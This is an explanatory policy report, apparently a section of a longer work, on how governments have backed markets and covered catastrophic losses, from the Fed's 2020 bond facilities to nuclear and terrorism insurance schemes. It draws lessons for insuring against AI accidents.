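In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors sold even investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. These bonds had lost more than 20 per cent of their value since February. Some very safe ones sold at such large discounts to government bonds that the risk of default could not explain the difference.

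On 23 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. It created one facility to buy new bonds directly from companies and another to buy existing bonds and shares in bond funds. It published eligibility rules the same day, including a minimum credit rating, and set a total of $300 billion for these facilities and a third one for other loans. On 9 April it raised the limit for the two bond facilities to $750 billion and admitted some companies that had recently lost their investment-grade rating, and it made its first purchases in May.

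Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2022), in *Whatever It Takes?*, found that a large investment-grade bond fund gained about 7 per cent on the day of the Fed's announcement and 14 per cent over three days. Across the whole market, these gains equalled about $500 billion and $1 trillion. Their draft puts the Fed's eventual purchases at around $50 billion, but the Fed's own reports show holdings of only about $14 billion in bonds and funds. The larger number may include Treasury money that the facilities held in reserve. Based on the $14 billion figure, the market gained about $36 on the first day for every dollar the Fed later spent.

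A possible explanation is that investors expected the Fed to buy far more if the crisis deepened. Suppose they thought it would buy $300 billion in any case and another $1.5 trillion if prices crashed again, and put the chance of a crash at 20 per cent. They would then expect purchases of

300 + 0.2 × 1,500 = 600

billion dollars on average, so the announcement would raise prices twice as much as the $300 billion alone. The rise in prices cannot confirm this, because a small programme that worked very well would have had the same effect.

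### Measuring the expected support from option prices

Option prices can separate the two explanations because each option pays out only in certain conditions. Kelly and colleagues used them to look for a floor under bank shares in general. Haddad and colleagues compared option prices before and after one announcement to find out how much support investors expected at each possible level of bond prices.

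The method starts from the prices of put options on the bond fund. Suppose the fund trades at $100, and a put that pays the amount by which the fund falls below $71 costs 30 cents more than one that pays the amount by which it falls below $69. An investor who buys the first put and sells the second receives $2 if the fund ends below $69 and nothing if it ends above $71. Paying 30 cents for a chance of $2 implies odds of about 15 per cent that the fund will end below roughly $70. Repeating this with puts at other levels gives the odds of every outcome for which options trade. Because option prices include a risk premium, these odds overstate the true chance of a crash.

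Haddad and colleagues did this with three-month options on 20 March, the last trading day before the announcement, and again on the 23rd. On the 20th, the options implied about a 15 per cent chance that the fund would lose 30 per cent or more. By the 23rd, that chance had almost disappeared.

They then matched the two sets of odds. If 15 per cent of outcomes were below $70 before the announcement and 15 per cent were below $98 after it, investors must have expected the Fed to turn a price of $70 into one of $98. In general,

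*F*₀(*p*) = *F*₁(*p* + *g*(*p*)),

where *p* is the future price without the Fed and *g*(*p*) is the support that investors expect at that price. *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the chances, before and after the announcement, that the fund ends below a given price. Their estimates for three levels, with the price before the announcement set at 100, imply the following:

| Price without the Fed | Expected support | Price with the Fed |
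|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 98 |
| 100 | 7% | 107 |
| 120 | 3% | 124 |

A further crash would have taken 30 points off the price without the Fed, but only nine with it. Investors therefore expected more than five times as much support in a crash, in percentage terms, as they did if conditions stayed the same. If the Fed's purchases are equally effective at moving prices in good times and bad, it would have had to buy about $1.5 trillion of bonds in a crash to provide that support. The Fed had not promised this in writing, and its written limit was a fifth of that amount. But it more than doubled the limit within three weeks, so investors were right not to treat it as final.

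Haddad and colleagues attribute at least half of the initial rise in bond prices to this expected extra support. The share seems to depend on the period, since the 7 per cent support expected in unchanged conditions is half of the three-day rise but nearly all of the first-day rise. Simon Business School, where Moreira works, gives a much smaller figure for a wider set of interventions in America, Britain, the euro area and Japan. Their effect on markets would have been about 20 per cent smaller without the expectation of more help in worse times.

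The method needs two assumptions. The first is that the Fed's support does not reverse the order of outcomes, so a worse crisis still means a lower bond price. This is reasonable, and if it were wrong, the true support in a crash would be even larger. The second is that the announcement did not change investors' general fear of a crash. This is harder to accept, because calming fear was much of its purpose. Haddad and colleagues checked this assumption against riskier corporate bonds, which the Fed did not at first offer to buy. Those bonds hardly reacted, so a general return of confidence cannot explain the result. But the announcement might still have made a panic in investment-grade bonds less likely, and the method would count that as extra support in a panic.

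Haddad and colleagues also asked what kind of crash the Fed would respond to. They combined options on government bonds with options on an index of default insurance to build an artificial corporate bond, whose price reflects interest rates and default risk but not disorder in the bond market. The risk of a crash was initially smaller for this artificial bond than for actual corporate bonds, and it fell less after the announcement. Investors apparently expected the largest purchases if bonds became much cheaper than default risk could justify.

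### After the Fed stopped buying

The Fed stopped buying corporate bonds at the end of 2020 and sold its holdings during 2021. Congress also barred the Treasury from funding the same facilities again without new legislation. If investors had believed that these steps ruled out further support, their expectation of it should have faded.

Haddad and colleagues found that the effect lasted. After March 2020, when insurance against a crash in shares became more expensive, the price of insurance against a crash in corporate bonds rose less than it had before. Corporate bond prices also reacted less to the VIX, an index of how widely investors expect share prices to swing, and the bonds' credit spreads moved less with the spreads implied by share options.

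Investors may have concluded that the Fed would intervene again in the next crisis. That belief could encourage companies to borrow too much, but it could also prevent needless panics. The evidence does not show which reading is right, and the years after 2020 differed from those before in many other ways, including much heavier government spending. Haddad and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 draft that such promises "persistently distort" prices, but softened this to "alter" in the version published in 2025.

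### Uninsured deposits in March 2023

American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. More than 90 per cent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, exceeded that limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. On Sunday 12 March, officials promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. They did not extend the promise to other banks, but the Federal Reserve offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds. It valued the bonds at face value, even if their market price had fallen.

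Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then described the policy differently almost every time she spoke. On 16 March she told senators the government would protect uninsured deposits only if a bank's failure threatened the wider system. On 21 March she told bankers that similar help could be warranted for smaller banks. On 22 March she said she had not considered insuring all deposits, and bank shares fell sharply. Her words may not have caused the fall, because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates at about the time she was speaking. On 23 March she said officials were prepared to take further action if warranted.

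Depositors react to doubt about a rescue more sharply than bondholders because leaving costs them so little, so uncertainty that would only raise the interest rate on a bond can cause a bank run. Suppose a company keeps $10 million at a bank that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and would lose a tenth of its uninsured money if the bank failed without a rescue. Its expected loss is $9,750 if there is no promise of rescue, and $1,950 if it thinks protection is 80 per cent likely. If moving the account costs $1,000, the company will still move it unless it thinks protection is at least about 90 per cent likely.

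Yellen probably could not have promised more, because a guarantee of all deposits would have covered more than $7 trillion in uninsured deposits and would probably have needed approval from Congress. The case-by-case approach did not save First Republic Bank, which failed on 1 May, though other regional banks survived. The government later charged larger banks about $16 billion for protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks that failed in March.

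### The Swiss guarantee to UBS

A week after the American announcement, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy its failing rival Credit Suisse. UBS had only a few days to examine the bank, so the government agreed to cover part of the losses on about 44 billion francs of assets that were hard to value. UBS would bear the first 5 billion francs of losses, and the government would bear all of the next 9 billion. Citigroup, by contrast, had kept a tenth of any loss beyond the initial amount it bore alone. UBS therefore had less of its own money at stake in the range the government covered, although the contract required it to manage the assets to keep losses down.

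The Swiss government and UBS announced the first-loss share and the limit with the takeover on 19 March and signed the contract in June. In April the lower house of parliament voted against the government's financial commitments, but the vote had no legal effect because the government had already bound itself under emergency powers. UBS gave up the guarantee in August without making a claim, after reviewing the assets and writing down their value. Switzerland could have afforded to pay the full 9 billion francs, and UBS knew exactly which losses it would have to bear itself.

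Other terms of the takeover were less exact, and they unsettled markets. The regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds while shareholders still received something, and similar bonds of other European banks fell steeply. Regulators in the euro area and Britain then announced, at no cost to the public, that shareholders in their countries would bear losses first, and prices partly recovered.

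### When an unlimited promise can work

The ECB could leave the amount of its promise open because nobody doubted that it could supply the euros, whereas Ireland's lenders came to doubt that Ireland could. An institution making such a promise can therefore benefit more from being able to create money than from writing the terms carefully.

The price of the asset must also depend on investors' fear. Italian bonds rose in price once investors believed that Italy would stay in the euro, and the higher price made Italy better able to pay. If the ECB had bought bonds, it would probably have been repaid. When confidence cannot remove the losses, even a central bank needs someone else to cover them. The Federal Reserve can lend only against adequate security, so in 2020 the Treasury put up money to absorb any losses from defaults on the corporate bonds.

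A treasury that covers physical or legal damage has at most the ability to pay. The US Treasury borrows in dollars, which the Federal Reserve issues, and could easily raise $50 billion after an AI accident. But it may spend only what Congress has authorized, so a secretary who promised "whatever it takes" might not be able to keep that promise. Euro-area governments and American states cannot rely on a central bank of their own to create the money.

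Most of the damage from an AI failure does not depend on fear, so a government cannot reduce it by reassuring people. If a runaway model wipes a hospital's records, calming investors does not lower the cost of restoring them or the damages a court awards. A government promise can reassure people that they will receive money, but the government then has to pay it. An unlimited promise could even increase the bill if claimants held out for more once they knew the state was paying.

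Fear would still cause some of the losses after an AI accident. Hospitals might switch off safe systems, and lenders might refuse to renew loans to developers uninvolved in the accident. A believable promise could prevent some of these losses at little cost, as it did for Italy and Spain. It would help if lenders had fled a sound company, but it could not restore the value of loans to a company whose customers had left for good.

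## Nuclear accident cover in the United States and Japan

A government that covers nuclear accidents has to expect to pay, because reassuring investors does not clean up contaminated land. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set who pays and how much, up to a limit. Japan's parliament passed a compensation law in 1961 that required a modest amount of cover and left almost everything beyond it to be settled after an accident.

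### The American layers

The owner of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused it. They pay through a retrospective premium, which falls due only after an accident and cannot exceed $158.0 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide

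0.5 + 95 × 0.158 = 15.5

billion dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A 5 per cent surcharge can raise the payment to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. That total is the liability limit, and the owners owe the public nothing beyond it.

A $5 billion accident would cost the insurers $500 million and the owners about $47 million per reactor. No owner must pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims would wait two years for the last of the money. Collecting the full $158.0 million per reactor would take more than six years. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, points out that the pool shrinks as reactors close and that the delay makes the payments worth less. At 5 per cent interest, $158 million in yearly instalments is worth about $132 million on the day of the accident.

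The government puts no money into either layer. Insurers originally offered only $60 million, so Congress added up to $500 million of public money. By 1982, retrospective premiums had replaced this public layer except for reactors below 100 megawatts. Owners of these smaller reactors buy at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays any further damages up to a total of $560 million, so it pays up to $486 million if the owner has $74 million of insurance. It also indemnifies the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion, though it can fine them for safety violations.

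### Above the American limit

If damages exceed the limit, the act, as quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, commits Congress to "thoroughly review" the accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". The act doesn't specify an amount, deadline or source of money. After a $50 billion accident at one large reactor, about $33.7 billion would depend on a new vote in Congress. Congress might pay all of it, make the nuclear industry pay, or do neither.

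The scheme is therefore precise for owners and insurers, who know the most they can lose to public claims, but not for the victims of a very large accident, because losses above the limit are covered only if Congress pays.

The Congressional Research Service applied the American scheme to an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, when three reactors at one Japanese plant released radiation. The limit would be $47.8 billion, because the industry's layer would apply once for each reactor. The damage to the public at Fukushima exceeded $90 billion, which would leave more than $42 billion for Congress to consider.

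### Why insurers took part

According to National Geographic, insurers in the 1950s did not want to cover nuclear power because they could not estimate its risks. One worry was that a single accident could produce claims on many policies. If an insurer had sold $20 million of cover each to a plant's owner, its builder and the maker of a faulty valve, one accident might cost it $60 million. The insurer could not easily tell in advance how many of its customers had worked on the plant.

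The American scheme removes this problem by directing all claims to one party, which is called channelling liability. Reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents. The insurer in the example could lose only the $20 million of cover it had sold to the owner. Victims also do not have to prove which company was at fault.

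Insurers also formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which is the only seller of this cover. In 2025 the average annual premium for a single-reactor plant's $500 million of insurance was about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The liability limit probably mattered more to owners than to insurers, whose policies have their own limits.

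Owners also give up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must first find that one has occurred, and in 1980 it decided that the accident at Three Mile Island did not meet the criteria.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and the insurers' staff advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers later paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Neither the owners of other reactors nor the government paid anything towards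 these claims.

The scheme did not cover the plant itself. Cleaning it up cost about $1 billion, of which the owner's property insurance paid about $300 million. The owner, its customers, other power companies, and the federal and state governments shared the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required every owner to carry property insurance for such cleanups, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

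Three Mile Island is the American scheme's largest test so far, and it shows that the insurance layer can pay quickly. But the claims used only about half of that layer, so nobody has seen how well the industry's shared layer works or what Congress would do if losses exceeded it.

### The 2024 extension

Congress expected the original act to last ten years, long enough for a new industry to establish itself. In 2024 it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission another 40 years to bring new reactors into the scheme, until the end of 2065, 108 years after the act was passed. Reactors already in the scheme keep their cover for as long as they operate, so the expiry date affects only companies planning new ones. According to the American Nuclear Society, a separate rule raised compulsory insurance from $450 million to $500 million on 1 January 2024.

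### Japan's law before Fukushima

Japan also made the operator solely liable, without requiring victims to prove fault, but it set no limit on what the operator owed. The compulsory cover was ¥5 billion at first, according to the industry association JAIF, and reached ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) per site in 2010. Private insurers covered ordinary accidents but would not cover those caused by earthquakes or tsunamis. The government covered those for a fee, up to the same ¥120 billion.

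| | United States now | Japan in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's liability | Capped at about $16.3 billion per incident | Unlimited |
| Cover arranged in advance | $500 million per site, then up to $165.9 million per reactor from all owners | ¥120 billion per site |
| Public money with stated terms | None for large reactors | Up to ¥120 billion for earthquakes and tsunamis |
| Beyond the arranged cover | Congress reviews the accident | "Aid", if the government thinks it necessary and the Diet agrees |

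In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's translation, section 16 of Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961) obliges the government to give an operator "such aid as is required" to pay compensation above the compulsory cover. But the duty applies only if the government considers aid necessary to achieve the law's aims, and only as far as the Diet authorizes it. The aid could be a grant, loan, guarantee or purchase of shares, and the law sets no amount, price or deadline.

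Even the operator's liability was uncertain. An operator owed nothing if "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" had caused the damage, and the government then had to take "necessary measures" to relieve victims. The law did not define how large such a disaster had to be.

### The months after the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The government concluded that the disaster was not exceptional enough to excuse the company from liability. Insurance Journal (2011) reported in May that JP Morgan put compensation at ¥2 trillion ($25 billion) in the first financial year, while Bank of America-Merrill Lynch said the bill could reach $130 billion. Officials were still arguing about whether to cap TEPCO's liability. The company's shares had been worth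 roughly $40 billion before the earthquake, and a cap could have determined whether they had any value.

By early June the shares had lost more than 90 per cent of their value, and the rating agency S&P had cut TEPCO's credit rating to below investment grade. Much of this would have happened under any law, since the company had lost a power plant and owed huge compensation. But the missing terms added to the uncertainty, because no law specified whether lenders would have to share the cost. In mid-May Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, suggested that banks should forgive some of their pre-accident loans to TEPCO, and bank shares fell.

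Victims had reason to fear TEPCO's bankruptcy, because its bondholders ranked ahead of them. For example, a power company might have assets worth ¥10 trillion and owe ¥5 trillion to bondholders, ¥4 trillion to banks and ¥6 trillion to victims. In bankruptcy, the bondholders would take ¥5 trillion, and the banks and victims would recover half of what they were owed, so the victims would get ¥3 trillion. If all creditors ranked equally, the victims would get ¥4 trillion. Bankruptcy would also have delayed payment and might have disrupted the electricity supply and the work at the damaged plant.

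Critics of rescuing TEPCO objected that it would protect shareholders and lenders from losses they had agreed to risk. Yasufumi Takahashi, an official who worked on the support plan, sets out both sides in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). He thought victims could not receive enough if TEPCO went bankrupt. One reason was that bondholders ranked ahead of victims, which the Diet could have changed before an accident.

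TEPCO asked for aid on 10 May. The government first made it agree to pay compensation without a limit set in advance, cut its costs and open its finances to an outside committee. On 13 May ministers approved a plan for a public body to finance the compensation, and on 3 August the Diet passed the law creating it, 145 days after the earthquake. The government approved the first grant plan on 4 November, almost eight months after the accident.

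Victims began receiving money sooner, when TEPCO started provisional payments in April. That month, a government committee issued its first guidelines on which losses qualified, and it kept adding to them until the following year. TEPCO's first claim form was about 60 pages long, came with a 160-page guide, and asked for receipts and proof of income, which many people fleeing the tsunami had left behind. The company simplified the form after public criticism. Officials could have drafted the form and much of the guidance before the accident.

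### Who is paying for Fukushima

The government gives the compensation body bonds, which the body can exchange for cash whenever TEPCO needs money. The body grants the cash to TEPCO, which does not have to repay it directly. Instead, all of Japan's nuclear operators make yearly contributions to the body, which uses them to repay the Treasury. Operators can include their ordinary contributions in electricity prices. TEPCO also makes a special contribution, which must come from its profits.

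Japan therefore created a shared industry layer like the American one, but only after the accident, when operators could no longer refuse to join or reduce their exposure by building fewer reactors. If contributions would threaten the electricity supply or place an extreme burden on customers, the government may add money that the industry does not repay.

The body also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares in July 2012, which gave the state control. Existing shareholders kept a diluted stake and received no dividends. TEPCO did not default on its bonds.

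By 25 April 2025 the company had paid about ¥11.55 trillion, including decontamination and other costs, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). That is 96 times the compulsory cover for one site. Almost all the money came from the state-backed body, which had provided about ¥11.49 trillion in grants by April 2026, as TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* shows. The grants were continuing in July 2026. The government's earthquake and tsunami cover had paid another ¥188.9 billion.

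The full cost, including dismantling the plant, may reach ¥23.4 trillion, of which TEPCO is due to bear about ¥17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). The total could rise because TEPCO has not begun full-scale removal of the melted fuel. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026) reports that Japan's Board of Audit estimates the state will recover its money in the 2050 financial year at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is.

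Leaving the amount open had the clear advantage of not tying it to early estimates. The first grant plan put compensation at ¥1 trillion, and two revisions raised this to about ¥2.5 trillion within six months. These estimates may have left out some of the costs in the later total, but a limit based on any of them would almost certainly have been too low. The Diet could have kept the amount open while settling in advance who would contribute, how creditors would rank and how victims could claim.

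After the accident, power companies asked for a limit on their liability, with the state covering losses above it. According to JAIF, Japan kept unlimited liability because the public would not have accepted a company escaping part of the responsibility for its own accident.

### Estimates of the American subsidy

A liability limit saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against larger claims. To estimate that saving, Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, started from the premiums that owners paid for their first $160 million of insurance and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They drew a curve consistent with both. In this type of curve, called log-logistic, the yearly chance that damage exceeds *x* is

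*S*(*x*) = 1 / [1 + (*x*/*α*)^*β*],

where *α* sets the scale of damage and *β* determines how quickly larger accidents become rarer. The average yearly cost of damage between the limit *K* and the worst case *M* is the area under the curve between them:

subsidy = ∫ *S*(*x*) d*x*, from *K* to *M*.

The liability limit gave nuclear operators an estimated subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the limit was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988. Raising the limit more than twelvefold removed less than two-thirds of the estimated subsidy, so most of the estimate came from extremely large and rare accidents.

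There is little data on accidents of that size, so the estimated subsidy depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the chance of damage above $1 billion is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit is $10 billion and the worst case is $100 billion, the subsidy per reactor per year is about $9,000 when *β* is 2. It rises to about $230,000 when *β* is 1 and $1.4 million when *β* is 0.5. The largest estimate is about 150 times the smallest, even though the chance of damage above $1 billion is the same in all three cases.

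Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million estimate to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

But Anthony Heyes later disowned the precision of both estimates in an article for the Cato Institute (2002). The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and charge accordingly, but he thought they knew no more than anyone else. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $39 million to $2.4 billion a year for a one-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time. Even his lowest figure is well above the corrected estimate. He did not show how he reached this range, so it deserves little weight.

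Economists also disagree about what to compare the limit with. These estimates assume that owners would otherwise insure against the full damage, but an owner might instead buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt after a larger accident. An owner worth $5 billion would then gain little from a $16.3 billion limit, because bankruptcy would have protected it anyway, though a much richer owner would gain more. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Geoffrey Rothwell himself later concluded that the act had given the industry no direct subsidy and that it provides victims with more money than they would get from a bankrupt owner.

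### Insurers and inspectors

American reactor owners pay only a small part of the industry's layer after their own accidents. An owner with one reactor pays about one cent of each extra dollar of damage between $500 million and the limit. But an accident can also destroy the owner's plant, which gives the owner a financial reason to deal with hazards particular to it. At Three Mile Island, the clean-up alone cost about 14 times as much as the public claims. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) therefore goes too far in objecting that the arrangement removes any such reason.

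Sharing the cost also gives owners a reason to monitor one another. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for another company's accident. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024), who wants a similar scheme for AI developers, describes two kinds of private inspection in the nuclear industry. One is by American Nuclear Insurers, which regularly sends specialist engineers to plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. Because the insurer has no competitors for liability cover, it can invest in studying risks without a rival copying its work, and owners cannot switch to a less demanding insurer.

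The other inspector is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry regulates itself. Any company that insures its property with the industry's mutual insurer must belong to INPO, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When the managers of one power company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

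Insurers had been covering American reactors for more than 20 years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, which counts against the idea that insurance keeps plants safe. Insurance alone had not led the industry to found INPO. The industry did so only after the accident, probably because it feared that another one would end nuclear power in America. But the accident is not a fair test of the present scheme, because each owner could then owe only $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, a small fraction of today's amount.

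Trout cites researchers who judged INPO very effective, but INPO's work coincided with stricter government regulation and better operator training. His evidence is mainly case studies and reasoning about incentives, which cannot separate INPO's effect from these other changes or show how many accidents the insurers' inspections prevented.

The evidence that a liability limit makes owners careless is no better. Heyes argues that a limit must weaken their incentive to take care, but found little or no data on the size of the effect. He quotes an economist's testimony in a Canadian court case about a similar limit. The economist said a memo from the power company Ontario Hydro showed that the company had discretion over safety and looked for alternatives to spending more on it. This suggests that regulation left the company room to save money on safety, but not that the company would have spent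 more with unlimited liability.

TEPCO's liability was unlimited, yet the company failed to protect Fukushima Daiichi against the tsunami. It could never have paid the whole bill itself, and it may have expected the state to help, so its liability was less than unlimited in practice. Its managers may also have taken the danger too lightly for any liability rule to influence them. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the disaster, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* recounts. The High Court found that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami.

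## Terrorism and shipping war-risk cover

Like the nuclear scheme, the American programme for terrorism losses collects money from the industry only after a disaster. Congress created it with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which makes the federal government a reinsurer of private insurers. The government has never paid a claim under the programme, so the evidence is limited to how insurers, lenders and investors behave before any payout.

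### From an attack to a payment

After an attack, insurers pay their customers under existing policies. They can claim part of the money back from the government only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the attack must be a violent or dangerous act that causes damage in the United States, with a few exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions. The attackers must also have been trying to coerce the American public or government, which would probably rule out an accident caused by a runaway AI model. The secretary cannot certify an attack that causes less than $5 million of insured losses. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act sets no deadline for the secretary's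 decision, which courts cannot review.

Three numbers then determine what each insurer receives, as Webel explained to Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025). The government pays nothing until certified losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer bears a deductible of 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the types of business insurance that the Act covers. Above that, the government pays 80 per cent. An insurer with covered premiums *P* and terrorism losses *L* receives

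*G* = 0.8 × max(*L* − 0.2*P*, 0).

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $20 billion of insured losses, which fall on three insurers (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Insurer | Covered premiums | Deductible | Loss | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 12 | 5.6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 9 | 20 | 9.6 |

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this reinsurance, but the government must recover some or all of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance. The compulsory amount is

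*R* = 1.4 × max(min(*T*, *A*) − *I*, 0),

where *T* is the total insured loss, *I* is the part that insurers bear and *A* is a retention for the whole industry. The U.S. Treasury Department's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts *A* at $58.7 billion. In the example, insurers bear $10.4 billion, so the government must collect $13.4 billion, 40 per cent more than it paid. That is about 4 per cent of one year's covered premiums. Customers of insurers that had no losses would pay the surcharge too.

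A much larger attack would cost taxpayers and policyholders more. Suppose insured losses are $150 billion, every insurer involved exceeds its deductible, and the deductibles total $30 billion. The programme has an annual limit of $100 billion, above which neither the government nor the insurers owe anything, so policyholders bear $50 billion. Of the first $100 billion, insurers bear $44 billion and the government pays $56 billion. The government must recover only $14.7 billion of its share, plus the 40 per cent addition, though it may choose to recover more. Congress has never raised the limit, which would be almost $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation since 2002.

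The $200 million trigger can leave a small insurer without help. An insurer with $100 million in covered premiums has a $20 million deductible, but if it loses $150 million in an attack that affects no other insurer, it receives nothing.

In return for the reinsurance, insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. The Act does not fix the price, and customers can refuse the cover. About three-quarters of eligible policies include some terrorism cover, not counting workers' compensation, where it is compulsory. But if a policy excludes all radioactive contamination, its terrorism cover can exclude a radioactive bomb, and Webel notes that most of these commercial policies have such exclusions. A business with terrorism cover could therefore receive no payment after a radioactive attack, even if the government certified it.

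### Britain's prepaid pool

In April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked part of the City of London, and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain. The following year insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer that its member insurers own. Members pay premiums in advance for cover on commercial property, and Pool Re has built up a fund of roughly £7 billion. If claims use up Pool Re's money, the British Treasury must lend it the rest, with no upper limit. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this promise and must repay any loan from later premiums.

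If £12 billion of claims reached Pool Re, it could pay about £7 billion immediately and would need to borrow about £5 billion, leaving aside any private reinsurance. The American government would have to raise the money for its whole share after the attack. This timing also changes who pays, because a company founded after the attack pays the surcharge, while one that had federal protection for 20 years and closed the day before the attack pays the government nothing.

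Charging in advance also lets the price reflect risk. Pool Re has long charged more for buildings in central London than for those in most of the country. American insurers, by contrast, earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 and paid none of it to the government for reinsurance.

Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for IRA bombs in the 1990s, without borrowing from the Treasury. But until Parliament changed the law in 2019, its terms allowed it to cover lost income only when physical damage had caused the loss. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, police closed Borough Market for more than a week, and traders lost income that Pool Re could not cover because their premises were undamaged. Like the US Treasury, the British Treasury decides whether an attack qualifies, but British insurers can take a refusal to a tribunal.

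### Missing cover and expiry dates

Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, of which reinsurers bore roughly two-thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began excluding terrorism, and businesses could hardly buy cover at any price. Many property lenders require insurance, so Congress feared that construction would stall. The economists Brown, Kroszner and Jenn concluded in *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance* that a temporary programme might be worth its cost if it gave private insurers time to adapt.

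After the Act passed, cover became widely available. Its median price fell from more than 7 per cent of a property premium in 2003 to around 3 per cent over the next decade. The Act must have helped with availability, because it obliged insurers to offer cover. The fall in price is harder to attribute to the Act, since fear of another attack on that scale probably faded too.

Congress intended the programme to last three years, but has since extended it four times and made it less generous. In 2003 the deductible was 7 per cent and the government covered 90 per cent of losses above it. On those terms, the government would pay $15.2 billion of the $20 billion loss in the example, instead of $9.6 billion. Cover remained available as the terms became less generous, so knowing the terms may have mattered more to insurers than how generous they originally were. But insurers could also afford to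 bear more of the risk, because the industry's capital roughly doubled in real terms.

An expiry date can disrupt the market before it arrives. A one-year policy sold on 1 July 2027 would run for six months past the programme's current end date. When the programme was due to expire at the end of 2014, insurers prepared exclusions that would remove terrorism cover if it ended. Congress missed the deadline, and the exclusions took effect for 12 days until President Obama signed an extension.

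BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for property owners, claims that this lapse caused technical loan defaults, slowed financing and put billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities at risk. The group wants Congress to renew the programme, and it does not say how many defaults there were. The lapse was too short to show whether insurers would cover terrorism without federal help, especially as Congress was expected to act soon.

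### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism the next day, but the Treasury secretary never certified it as one. Property and casualty claims were apparently below $5 million, and if so, he had no power to certify it. Even with certification, the government would have paid nothing, because losses were far below the programme's trigger, then $100 million.

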